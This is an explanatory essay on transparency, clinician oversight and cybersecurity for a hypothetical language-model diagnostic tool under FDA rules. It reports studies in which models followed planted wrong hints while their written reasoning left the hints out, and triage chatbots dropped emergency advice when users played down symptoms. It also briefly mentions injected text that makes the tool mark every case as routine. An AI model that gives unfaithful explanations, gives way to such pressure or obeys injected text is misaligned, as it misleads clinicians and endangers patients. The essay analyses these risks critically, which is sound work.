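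A filled-in example shows the format at its best. The imaginary device reads a ten-second heart tracing and reports whether the patient probably has "Disease X". In a study of 25,000 patients at five health systems, its sensitivity (the share of sick patients it flags) was 84% and its specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) was 83%. The FDA then translates this for a group of 1,000 patients, of whom 20% have the disease:

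- True positives: 1,000 × 0.20 × 0.84 = 168
- False positives: 1,000 × 0.80 × 0.17 = 136

So 304 patients get a positive result, and 168 of them (55%) have the disease. The other 32 sick patients get a false negative. These numbers depend heavily on which patients are tested. In a clinic where only 2% of patients have the disease, the same sensitivity and specificity would give about 17 true positives and 167 false ones, so only 9% of positive results would be correct. An accuracy figure can therefore mislead even a careful reader if the intended population isn't stated.

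The Disease X device is much simpler than a language model, though. It checks for one disease, takes one kind of input and can show three messages, one of which is an error. The example language-model tool may name hundreds of diseases in any order, and no single pair of figures describes its performance.

### What the maker of the example tool can supply

The table applies the main items to the example tool. The maker rents its model, so the model's developer has some of the information, and some of it doesn't exist.

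| Item | The tool's maker can supply | Only the model's developer knows | Nobody can supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Users, settings, patients and conditions | Nothing more | Nothing more |
| Inputs and outputs | Accepted inputs and the meaning of each urgency level | Limits it has found on what the model handles well | A list of everything people will type |
| Performance | Sensitivity for each tested disease and the rate of urgent cases marked as routine, with confidence intervals | Unpublished results of its own medical tests | Accuracy for every combination of symptoms |
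| Repeatability | How often the list changes when the same case is run again or reworded | Changes in how it runs the model | A promise that rewording never changes the answer |
| Training data | Any data the maker added, and the guidelines the tool looks up | Sources, filtering and cut-off date | A complete account of the contents |
| Under-represented groups | Numbers and results for each group in its own tests | Any analysis it made of the training text | Each group's share of the training text, which mostly carries no such labels |
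| Failure modes | Those found in testing and complaints | Those found in its other customers' products | A complete list |
| Confidence in one answer | How often answers of that kind were right in testing | Internal scores it does not release | Certainty about this patient |
| Logic | Sources consulted, written reasons, and tests of those reasons | Access to the model's internal computation | A full account that a doctor could follow |
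| Local acceptance test | Test cases and instructions | Nothing more | The result at a hospital that has not run the test |
| Updates | Changes to the program and its instructions | Changes to the model and their timing | The effect on every diagnosis |

The maker can fill in the performance rows without knowing how the model works, because it can test the finished tool as a whole. But this testing takes many patients. To estimate a sensitivity of around 90% to within five percentage points, the maker needs about 140 patients who have the disease. For 100 diseases, that makes 14,000 confirmed cases, and equally precise results by age or sex would require more. Realistically, the maker would give solid figures on the label for the common and dangerous conditions and state plainly that it has not measured the rest.

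Training data is the weakest part of the list, but this may matter less than it seems. A doctor can use the fact that only 12 patients in the maker's tests were pregnant, but can do little with the fact that the model is a "transformer" (the standard design for language models) trained on a large body of text. Good test results for each subgroup of patients can make up for much of the missing information about training data, as long as the test cases are new to the model. The maker can't be sure of that with published cases, so it would do better to use unpublished records or have doctors write new cases.

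Updates are a more serious gap. The regulators recommend timely notice of changes, but the maker can't notify users of a change it hasn't been told about.

### Whether a model's written reasons count as its logic

A language model will supply reasons for the logic row whenever its instructions call for them, but those reasons may be plausible without being faithful, meaning that they sound right but don't match what actually produced the answer. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, concludes that simply asking a model to explain itself does not ensure faithfulness. According to the survey, older methods that approximate a complicated model with a simple one to estimate which inputs mattered may not truthfully explain the original model either.

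People outside the big AI companies usually can't inspect a commercial model's computation, so they change the input and see whether the answer changes. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues did this in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) with GPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were current in 2025. Each model answered 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and wrote out its reasoning. The researchers then blanked out the material behind one reasoning step at a time and asked again. The answer changed for only about 10% of the steps.

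*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) reports a similar test on six mostly smaller models with 150 questions. Each model named the clinical concepts behind its answer, and the researchers deleted them from the question one by one. The answer changed for 23.3% of the concepts. The rate was highest for anatomical findings, at 31.8%, and lowest for symptoms, at 19.2%, which is discouraging for a tool that works mainly from symptoms.

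However, these percentages probably make the explanations look worse than they are, because deleting one item at a time can't detect a reason when the remaining ones are enough to support the same conclusion. Suppose a patient has crushing chest pain, sweating and pain down the left arm. A good doctor would still suspect a heart attack if any one of these were missing, but that wouldn't mean that none of them mattered.

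The same problem affects the most striking result in the paper by Bolla and colleagues. Concepts cited for correct answers passed the deletion test less often (21%) than concepts cited for incorrect ones (40%). The researchers read this as a sign that models reach right answers by shortcuts and rationalise them afterwards. But an easy case has many clues pointing to the same answer, so deleting one shouldn't change it. An unstable answer may also change by chance on a second run, and the test would count that as proof that the deleted concept mattered. In the paper's worked example, one concept that passed was DiGeorge syndrome, a diagnosis that the model had supplied and that doesn't appear in the case as printed.

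Removing steps slightly lowered overall accuracy for all three models. Afolabi and colleagues also reported that it helped more often than it hurt, but they were comparing a rate among the few questions a model first got wrong with a rate among the many it first got right.

Their experiment with hints is much harder to explain away. They added a line to each question stating that a particular wrong option was correct. ChatGPT chose that option in 74% of cases, Claude in 80% and Gemini in 85%, although all three had scored between 86% and 92% without hints. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint about half the time, and the other two models' explanations almost never did. The researchers' automatic text search could have missed subtle mentions, but that is unlikely to account for a gap this large. The hints evidently changed many answers whose written explanations didn't mention them.

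Not every irrelevant cue had this effect. When the worked examples in the prompt always had the correct answer in position B, the models showed almost no tendency to pick B. Newer models may also be less influenced by hints, or mention them more often. But doctors' notes are full of hints. If a doctor types "probably just anxiety" at the end of a history, the tool could move a panic attack to the top of its list and cite only the symptoms as its reason. The doctor would then mistake their own guess for an independent opinion.

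A model's written reasoning is sometimes more trustworthy. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to reach the answer, and other work in which models kept producing reasoning long after they had reached an answer. Models may therefore explain a difficult case that requires several linked steps better than an obvious one.

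According to *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a model can be complete and correct even though its stated reasoning did not cause its answer. Neither a careful reading of the explanation nor a checklist that scores its text can detect this, so an evaluator has to vary something and see whether the answer changes.

Whether written reasons count as logic depends on which half of the regulators' definition one uses. They are poor evidence of "how an output or result was reached", and a maker shouldn't present them as such evidence without testing them. They can be more useful as "the basis for a decision or action", because a doctor can check them against the patient and the medical literature. For example, heavy periods are a known cause of iron deficiency, and a blood test will show whether the patient has it, however the model reached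 its answer. This use is also closer to the independent-review condition for decision support, which concerns the basis of a recommendation.

The screen should label the explanation "Findings that support this diagnosis" rather than "Why the tool chose this diagnosis", because a doctor can verify the findings, but the maker probably can't back up a claim about how the tool computed its answer. It would also help to list the findings that count against the diagnosis. Even when the argument for one patient's diagnosis is sound, the doctor needs test results to judge how the tool will handle the next patient.

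The FDA wrote in the draft guidance that badly designed explainability tools could "significantly mislead users", and it recommends that makers validate them through testing. It added that a complete explanation may not be feasible for some deep neural networks. The 2024 principles call for a model's logic only when it is available, so a maker who can't supply it may leave it out, which is better than supplying a false explanation.

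### What the public summaries contain

The FDA publishes a summary of the evidence behind its decision for most authorised devices. These summaries are often the only official account of a device available to the public. They vary so much in format and detail that researchers have started using language models to extract facts from them.

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, used GPT-4.1 to read 1,227 summaries of AI-enabled devices authorised between 1995 and July 2025. Only 54% mentioned any clinical testing. About 10% described a prospective study, which collects new data according to a plan instead of using old records. That share barely changed over the years. The share that mentioned testing at more than one site rose from about 20% to over 50%. In a sample of 78 devices, the model agreed with human reviewers on whether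 the summary mentioned clinical testing in only 81% of cases.

A maker may have run a study that its summary omits, and the FDA may have seen it in the confidential application. This possibility matters for judging safety but makes little difference to transparency, because doctors can't use a study they aren't told about. Even the studies in the summaries may be hard to follow up. HealthDay (2026) reports that Rawan Abulibdeh of the University of Toronto and colleagues could link only 2.5% of 1,357 devices to registered prospective trials. The share would be much higher if a tenth of devices had a prospective study and makers had registered them all.

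Details about patients and accuracy are scarcer still. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* examined the 168 devices that the agency authorised in 2024. Fewer than a fifth of them had complete figures for sensitivity and specificity, and 15.5% of the summaries reported race or ethnicity. From the other summaries, a doctor could not tell whether the maker had tested the device on patients of the same race or ethnicity as their own. The audit describes the demographic reporting as an improvement on earlier years.

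Europe has had a similar problem. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* cites an earlier survey of 100 AI products on the European market, which found that only 36 had peer-reviewed evidence of performance.

The summaries may not reveal what kind of AI a device contains. The public summary for UpDoc, the first cleared device reported to use a patient-facing language model, never mentions a language model, so a count based on the summaries would miss it. Under the draft guidance, a summary would state that the device uses AI, name the class of model, and describe the development and test data and any plans for updates. This would fix many of the problems the audits found if makers followed it, but the audits so far suggest that many makers won't do so voluntarily.

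### Whether more information makes use safer

Information about a device makes its use safer only if people find it, understand it, and change their behavior for the better. There is less evidence that these steps happen than regulators' confidence in transparency suggests.

In the draft guidance, the FDA states that research has shown that model cards increase users' trust and understanding, and that appropriate transparency information more than doubles willingness to use a device. It cites no study for either claim. Better understanding would be a benefit, but greater trust and willingness to use a device are good only if the device performs well. A reassuring model card for a poor device could do harm. A better measure would be whether users trust a device more when it is right and less when it is wrong.

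Much of the existing information may never reach patients in a usable form. AuntMinnie's *FDA defines 'transparency' for AI medical devices* reported in 2024 on a commentary by FDA scientists, who noted that few AI products explained how their algorithms work in terms consumers could understand. This problem would be worst in the patients' version of the example tool, because someone with chest pain is unlikely to open the section on subgroup performance.

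Hospitals have more time and expertise, but many don't do the checking that transparency is supposed to make possible, such as running a local acceptance test. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of AI in hospitals, cites survey data in which 47.4% of hospitals had not assessed the accuracy of their AI tools and 51.4% had no protocol for assessing bias. It also cites a survey of hospitals that had adopted AI, in which 70.7% had assessed accuracy and 56.9% had assessed bias.

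Disclosure can be useful even if most users ignore it. A maker that has to publish results for women over 75 must first test the tool on them, and may find a fault it can fix before release. Researchers and journalists can read the figures on behalf of everyone else, as the audits show, and a buyer for a large hospital group can use them to reject a product. These benefits depend on makers publishing unfavorable results as well as favorable ones.

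However, the FDA warns that telling people about a significant clinical risk may not be enough to control it. If the example tool often marked heart attacks in women as routine, mentioning this under "limitations" would do little to reduce the danger. The maker should fix the tool or stop it from assigning an urgency level in those cases.

The FDA suggests that a maker relying on information to control a risk should show that users can find and apply that information, if possible in the setting where they make clinical decisions. For the example tool, the maker could give doctors a set of cases that includes some patients from groups on which the tool had barely been tested. Half the doctors would get the warning about those groups in the manual, and the rest would see it beside the diagnosis. If neither half of the doctors checks those cases more carefully than the others, the warning has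 failed, even if it is clearly written.

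## Human oversight: how well people and the tool perform together

Principle 7 of the 2021 document tells makers to focus on the "human-AI team", which means measuring how well the user and the software perform together. In MHRA's edition, principle 8 also says that test plans should consider how the team uses the device, and principle 10 covers retraining that could harm the model's performance when the team uses it.

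### The human-AI team

When doctors use the example tool, the team's accuracy is the share of patients for whom the doctor settles on the right diagnosis after seeing the ranked list. The tool's own accuracy is the share of patients for whom the list is right. Human approval is a rule that a doctor must sign off each output before it affects care. A hospital can enforce that rule every time and still have poor team accuracy, because a doctor can sign without thinking about the case.

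Suppose the tool ranks a panic attack above a blood clot in the lung, the doctor agrees, and the patient goes home with the clot. The hospital has followed its approval rule, but the tool and the team have both failed. If the tool had ranked the clot first and the doctor had dismissed it, a test of the software alone would have counted the case as a success, even though the team got the diagnosis wrong.

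### Human factors testing

The FDA already uses human factors testing to check that people can operate a device safely. The maker first lists the critical tasks, the steps where a user's mistake could cause serious harm. It tries out early versions on small groups and fixes whatever confuses them. In a final validation test, people who resemble the real users carry out the critical tasks with the finished product in realistic conditions, without help. Observers record errors and near misses, then interview the participants to find out why they happened. The maker has to correct the design or explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.

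In 2016 guidance, the FDA recommends testing with at least 15 people from each distinct group of users. The maker of the example tool would need separate groups for doctors and patients. The critical tasks for these users might include entering a medical history, reading the urgency level, and noticing a warning that the maker tested the tool only on adults.

Fifteen people are enough to find common problems. If a screen confuses one user in ten, the chance that it will confuse at least one of 15 users is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or 79%. For a problem that affects one user in 50, the chance is only 26%.

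But the maker can't use this method to estimate reliably how often doctors will catch a wrong diagnosis. If nine of 15 doctors caught a planted error, the measured rate would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 32% to 84%. A usability test may also not count misplaced trust as an error. A doctor who reads "panic attack", understands it and records it correctly has used the device as intended, even if the patient has a clot. To measure how well doctors and the tool perform together, the maker needs a larger study of cases with known diagnoses, in which some of the tool's outputs are wrong.

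### The argument for a clinician in the loop

People often defend a fallible diagnostic tool on the grounds that a clinician makes the final decision. This makes the tool safer only if three premises hold:

1. The clinician can recognise the tool's errors.
2. The clinician has time to check.
3. The clinician doesn't discard correct advice.

The third premise gets the least attention, but it can determine the outcome. Suppose the tool is wrong in 10% of cases and the clinician catches 60% of those errors. The table shows the results for 1,000 cases if the clinician also overturns 5% or 10% of the correct outputs.

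| | 5% wrongly overturned | 10% wrongly overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the tool | 100 | 100 |
| Errors the clinician catches | 60 | 60 |
| Errors that get through | 40 | 40 |
| Correct outputs the clinician overturns | 45 | 90 |
| Errors by the team | 85 (8.5%) | 130 (13%) |

In the first column, the clinician and the tool together do slightly better than the tool alone. In the second, they do worse than the tool alone, even though the clinician is just as good at catching errors.

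If *e* is the tool's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the clinician catches, and *o* the share of correct outputs that the clinician overturns, then:

team error = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*o*

The clinician helps when *o* is less than *ec*/(1 − *e*), which in this example is 6.7%. If the tool's error rate falls to 2% and the clinician still catches 60% of its errors, the limit falls to 1.2%. When the tool is more accurate, clinicians can therefore overrule fewer of its correct answers before they add more errors than they remove.

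This simplified calculation assumes that a clinician who spots an error then finds the right diagnosis, and it counts all errors equally. Ordering an unnecessary blood test does much less harm than sending home a patient who is having a heart attack, so a team that makes more errors could still be safer. Even so, makers and hospitals that rely on a clinician's review should be able to give some estimate of *c* and *o*, and the trials suggest that neither is as favourable as people might hope.

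### Models tested without a doctor

The first premise gets harder to defend as the models improve. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that directs language models through a diagnosis step by step. It can ask for more information, order tests and revise its working diagnosis. The study used two sets of simulated cases. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

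These large gaps are probably not specific to one company's model. An earlier version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, 2025), reported that the system improved the performance of models from several developers. But the physicians worked alone, whereas a generalist would normally consult a specialist about a baffling patient. The cases also came from written records, so nobody had to get a clear description of symptoms from a frightened patient.

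More importantly for principle 7, the evaluation compared the system with physicians but did not measure how physicians perform when they use it. Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will use the system and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. As described, that study would not measure physicians' performance with the system either.

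Another study in *Science* did include real emergency department cases. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o1, which is now well behind the best models, consistently outperformed physicians on a range of hard diagnostic tasks. A doctor who would have missed the diagnosis without help probably could not reliably tell when such a model is wrong. But recognising a bad answer can be easier than producing a good one, especially when the bad answer conflicts with something the doctor can see in the patient.

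### Doctors with and without a model

The first well-known trial of doctors working with a language model found disappointingly little benefit. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) randomised 50 physicians to work through written cases with GPT-4 or with conventional resources only. The median scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians with conventional resources.

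Later trials have been more encouraging. In 2025 the same group tested 92 physicians on patient management decisions, and those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher but took about two minutes longer per case. Everett and colleagues (2026) randomised 70 clinicians to conventional resources or to one of two ways of working with a model designed for collaboration. In both, the clinician and the model each assessed the case, and the model then summarised where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians who saw the model's opinion first scored 85%, those who gave their own first scored 82%, and those with conventional resources scored 75%. The model alone scored 90%, but the difference between it and the clinicians who used it was not statistically significant.

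So the design of the collaboration seems to matter, and doctors now benefit from a model on average. But *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper about second opinions from language models, points out that the doctor and model together did not automatically beat the model alone in either of the later trials. It also cites a review in which the benefit to clinicians varied a lot with the model and the type of case, and publication bias was a substantial concern.

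The most useful numbers for the worked example come from dermatology. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians from 21 countries answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered unaided, then saw the answer from CORA, a language model tool, with passages from its sources, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones.

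The published counts are enough to calculate both rates in the formula. CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, or 12.5%. The physicians' final answer was right in 31 of those 92, so they caught about 34% of its errors. Their final answer was wrong in 67 of the 644 decisions where CORA was right, or about 10%. The team's error rate was therefore 17.4%, much lower than the physicians' unaided 29.2% but higher than CORA's 12.5%. This is the same pattern as in the second column of the table, but with a lower catch rate.

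In most of the 67 cases, the physician had started with a wrong answer and kept it, so failing to change a wrong answer was a bigger problem in this study than trusting the tool too much. The comparison is limited because no group took a second look without CORA, and because a doctor choosing from a list of answers has less chance to use experience than one with a patient in the room.

### Automation bias

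Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement should have overruled it. Researchers studied it in aviation, medicine and the military long before language models existed. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites an influential 2010 review that explained the bias by people giving less of their limited attention to whatever the machine seems to be handling. The paper adds that language models' fluent explanations make their advice seem more credible.

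Researchers can measure the effect directly by planting errors in the tool's recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that ran in Pakistan in summer 2025, in which 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Half could consult correct recommendations from GPT-4o, and the other half could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Physicians in the error-free group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% in the group with errors, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment.

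That difference is an average over all six cases. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. Participants could also choose whether to consult the model, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The effect on doctors who read a flawed recommendation may therefore have been larger still.

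The trial shows that training of this kind is not enough to protect doctors from bad advice. It doesn't show that a typical product makes doctors perform worse, because there was no group without a model and few makers would sell a tool that was wrong half the time. Doctors might do better or worse with a good tool. It would mislead them less often, but they might also check it less carefully because it was nearly always right.

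The decision support exclusion depends on doctors being able to review the basis for a recommendation. In the dermatology study, showing them the evidence behind an answer helped in some cases and backfired in others. Chanda and colleagues asked the doctors whether each passage supported CORA's answer. The table shows how often the doctors made the right decision when they and CORA had initially disagreed.

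| | At least one passage seemed supportive | No passage seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong: physician switched | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.0% (17 of 50) |
| CORA wrong, physician right: physician held firm | 34.8% (8 of 23) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

When CORA was wrong, physicians who had the correct answer nearly always kept it if CORA's sources looked unhelpful, but gave it up in 15 of 23 cases if the sources looked helpful. A passage about the right disease can look like proof even when it lacks the fact needed to settle the question.

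Those bottom-row figures come from only 48 decisions, and the researchers didn't vary the quality of the sources. The physicians also rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have found a passage convincing because the answer had already persuaded them. Still, a maker can't assume that citations will lead doctors to check. *AI Consilium* cites similar evidence from an earlier randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, in which systematically biased AI advice lowered clinicians' accuracy and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

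*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) provides some evidence on the second premise, about time. In the study, pathology experts used AI support to estimate the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), they dropped a correct judgement for wrong AI advice. They switched from wrong to right only 29 times. Time pressure did not make the harmful switches more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. This one modest study used descriptive statistics and an image tool, so it can't establish how a rushed doctor would handle a ranked list of diagnoses.

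A larger trial of AI support for lung pathology found far less harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that pathologists' accuracy got worse after they saw the AI's prediction in only 32 of 5,264 observations, or 0.6%. In 12 of those, they adopted a wrong prediction. The AI was wrong 120 times in total, so the pathologists followed about a tenth of its wrong predictions. They were specialists looking at the same slide as the software, which probably made its mistakes easier to spot.

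The harm from automation bias is also limited. A doctor who accepts every output makes exactly as many errors as the tool, because *c* and *o* are both zero. If the tool is better than the doctor, patients are still better off than they would be with the doctor alone. But the approval step prevents no errors, so a hospital is mistaken to count it as a safeguard.

### The Penda Health deployment in Kenya

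Nearly all of this evidence comes from written cases. An important exception is *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025), a study by OpenAI and Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi. It covered 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics. Some clinicians had AI Consult, a tool that reviewed the record as they filled it in and interrupted only when it found a likely serious problem. Independent physicians who reviewed a sample of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool.

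With AI Consult, the clinician makes the decision and the software checks it, which reverses the usual arrangement. A clinician who has already committed to a diagnosis is less likely to adopt the tool's first idea without thinking. The tool's mistakes also matter less, since a missed problem leaves the patient no worse off than before. The remaining danger is that a false alarm persuades the clinician to change a correct plan.

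The results are promising, but OpenAI helped run this study of a tool built on its own model, and the researchers found no significant difference in how patients said they felt afterwards. Penda also had to actively encourage clinicians to use the tool before it had its full effect, so a company that only added the same feature to a record system might see a smaller benefit.

### Patients as users

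In the patients' version of the example tool, the human in the team is the patient, who usually can't check the output. Someone with chest pain has no independent way to tell whether "muscle strain" is a mistake. So the first premise of the argument for a clinician in the loop fails, and the patient mainly provides information and acts on the answer.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested how well people assess medical scenarios with help from a language model. They gave 1,298 adults in the UK one or two of ten scenarios to act out. Each participant had to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers assigned some participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The rest used whatever they normally would,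 mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

When given the full scenario directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group. These people chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about as often as the control group. The models alone chose it in 56.3% of cases, so they were not especially good at judging urgency either.

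In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important details. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of all conversations, and when they did, participants often left it out of their final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and participants were barely better than chance at picking out the correct ones. Two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

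These models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions and judge urgency more accurately. The participants were also healthy people reading a script, who might have been more thorough or more frightened with real symptoms. But the gap between 95% and 35% is so wide that nobody should infer a patient-facing product's safety from the model's score alone. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with language models simulating patients, which did better than the real people. The simulated results were only weakly related to the real ones for choosing a course of action and unrelated for identifying conditions, so a maker can't substitute simulated patients for real users in testing.

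More recent tests suggest that judging urgency is still a problem. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a structured study in which ChatGPT Health recommended too little care in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. Making the product more cautious across the board would reduce the first kind of error but increase the second. The same paper cites a 2026 poll in which 32% of US adults said they had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to decide whether to see a provider.

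A patient can also talk a chatbot out of good advice. *SIM-UT* (2026) tested triage chatbots built on ChatGPT, Claude and MedGemma, an open medical model, in more than 5,000 turns of simulated conversation. The chatbots recognised emergencies such as bleeding in pregnancy at first, but tended to back down when the simulated user played down the symptoms, for instance by claiming the bleeding had almost stopped. Simulated users are a poor guide to how often this would happen in reality, but real patients do play down their symptoms. A patient who wants to avoid a trip to hospital will probably rate the reassuring answer highly, so the failure would raise user satisfaction scores.

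Patients who volunteer for studies may be better than most at using a diagnostic chatbot. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) describes a trial of one with real patients at a primary care clinic. The participants tended to be younger than the clinic's other urgent care patients, and 55% reported high health literacy. A maker would need to recruit older people and those who struggle with medical forms, since they are the most likely to leave out a symptom or misread the chatbot's answer.

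The FDA acknowledged part of this problem in its 2024 background paper, where it wrote that devices delivering care directly to patients, with little or no professional oversight, will create a need for new kinds of evidence. For the patients' version of the example tool, the most informative study would probably be similar to the one by Bean and colleagues but larger, and would test the finished product with a sample of the people who will use it.

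### Loss of skill

Doctors may also catch fewer of the tool's errors over time. A doctor who reads the tool's list before thinking about each case gets less practice at diagnosis and may become worse at recognising the tool's mistakes. In the worked example, if the catch rate fell from 60% to 40% and the doctor still overturned 5% of correct outputs, the team's error rate would rise from 8.5% to 10.5%, which is worse than the tool alone.

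The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths that may become cancerous. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find these growths. In procedures without AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in workload or the mix of patients may explain some of the drop. Reasoning through a patient's history is also a different skill from spotting a growth on a screen, so although a similar effect on diagnosis is plausible, it is unproven.

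Some loss of skill may be acceptable, and few people mind that doctors now rely on laboratory machines for tests their predecessors did by hand. Diagnostic skill is different because a hospital using the example tool relies on its doctors to catch the tool's errors and would need them to work without it during an outage. Trainees are a particular worry because they may never develop the judgement that experienced doctors risk losing. To detect a decline, a hospital could have doctors record their own diagnosis before seeing the tool's list, at least for some patients, and compare their unaided accuracy from year to year.

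### Whether oversight may come to lower accuracy

Some people draw a more radical conclusion from the trials. They argue that if the model alone does better than the doctor with the model, requiring a doctor's approval causes deaths. The arithmetic supports them if the tool is accurate enough. Suppose a tool has a 2% error rate, and a clinician catches 60% of its errors but overturns 5% of its correct outputs. The team's error rate would be 5.7%, nearly three times the tool's own. For their review to reduce errors, doctors would have to be much more selective about when they overrule the tool.

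One weakness of this view is that the trials mostly use written cases in which someone has already done much of a doctor's work. A real patient may mention the important symptom last, or not at all. Bean and colleagues showed how much performance can fall when an untrained person supplies the information. A doctor who takes the history and examines the patient may make the tool more accurate before it produces any output to approve, and comparing scores on finished cases does not measure this contribution.

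Errors also differ in how serious they are and who makes them. A doctor may overturn a correct but low-risk diagnosis to rule out something dangerous, and a scoring system will count this as a mistake. A faulty tool may repeat the same error with every similar patient in every hospital that uses it, while doctors' mistakes are more varied. For this reason alone, occasional review by doctors could be worthwhile even if it slightly lowered average accuracy.

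The evidence doesn't yet justify removing doctors from diagnosis, but it weakens the case for making them approve every output. A better arrangement might be to have the doctor take the history and commit to a diagnosis, and have a second doctor review the case only when the first doctor and the tool disagree about something dangerous. To find out whether that is safer, a maker would have to compare it with the doctor alone, the tool alone, and the usual approval step, in the same or similar patients. None of the trials described here made all of these comparisons.

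## Security over the life of the device

A trial of doctors using the example tool is informative only if they later use the same tool the researchers tested. An attacker who changed the tool's instructions could make it mark every heart attack as routine, and doctors would have no obvious way to tell. The 2021 principles contain little about this danger, but device law is unusually specific about it.

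### Security, privacy and reliability

Device security means preventing people from accessing, changing, misusing or disabling a device without permission. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), the guidance now in force, sets five objectives. A device should accept data and software only from genuine sources, let each user do only what their role allows, be available when needed, keep confidential data secret, and take updates safely and quickly.

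Privacy is separate from safety, though one break-in can damage both. If a thief copies 5,000 patient histories from the example tool and changes nothing, the patients lose their privacy but their diagnoses are unaffected. The FDA generally doesn't count this as a direct effect on safety and leaves it to health privacy law. A stolen password to the tool's instructions does concern the FDA, because someone could use it to harm patients.

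The FDA advises makers to judge security risks by exploitability, meaning how easily someone could take advantage of a weakness, because past frequency is a poor guide to what an attacker will do. Suppose the tool drops the last line of very long patient histories. If nobody is trying to make the tool fail, this is a reliability problem that might spoil one case in 10,000, and the maker could reasonably leave it until the next release, but an attacker who knew about the bug could trigger it every time.

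### Why security has its own statute

Until December 2022, the FDA relied on its general power to require safe and effective devices, supported by non-binding guidance from 2014 and 2016. Congress then added section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

Congress likely singled out security partly because attacks had already disrupted care. The FDA cites WannaCry, ransomware (software that locks files until the victim pays) that hit hospitals and devices around the world, and a 2020 attack that forced a German hospital to divert patients. *Cybersecurity Risk Analysis for Medical Devices in the Era of Evolving Technologies* (Chase, Christey Coley and colleagues, 2026) adds an attack on Elekta's cloud services that affected cancer treatment at more than 170 facilities.

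Security is also easier to legislate than good teamwork between a doctor and a program, because Congress can order a company to supply a patch or a list of components, and an official can check whether it did.

### What section 524B requires

The U.S. Code section *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* covers "cyber devices", which are devices that contain software the applicant has validated, installed or authorised, that can connect to the internet, and that have features that could be open to attack. The FDA reads the internet condition broadly. A USB port or a Bluetooth chip is enough, even if the maker never intended the device to go online.

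The patients' version of the example tool is clearly a cyber device. The doctors' version is one only if it is a medical device. If it qualifies for the decision support exclusion, section 524B doesn't apply, even though it is open to the same attacks.

Anyone applying to sell a cyber device has these duties:

1. Submit a plan for finding and dealing with vulnerabilities after release.
2. Maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of security, and make patches available for the device and related systems.
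3. Give the FDA a software bill of materials, which lists the software components in the device.
4. Meet any further security requirements that the FDA sets by regulation.

The plan has to include coordinated disclosure, in which outsiders who find a flaw can report it to the maker and the maker has a procedure for making it public. The FDA also recommends that the plan name the staff responsible, the sources they will watch and the timetable for patches. The example tool's maker would have to distinguish reports of vulnerabilities, such as a researcher's finding that one sentence in a referral letter makes the tool call any case routine, from reports of errors, such as a doctor's finding that the tool missed a blood clot.

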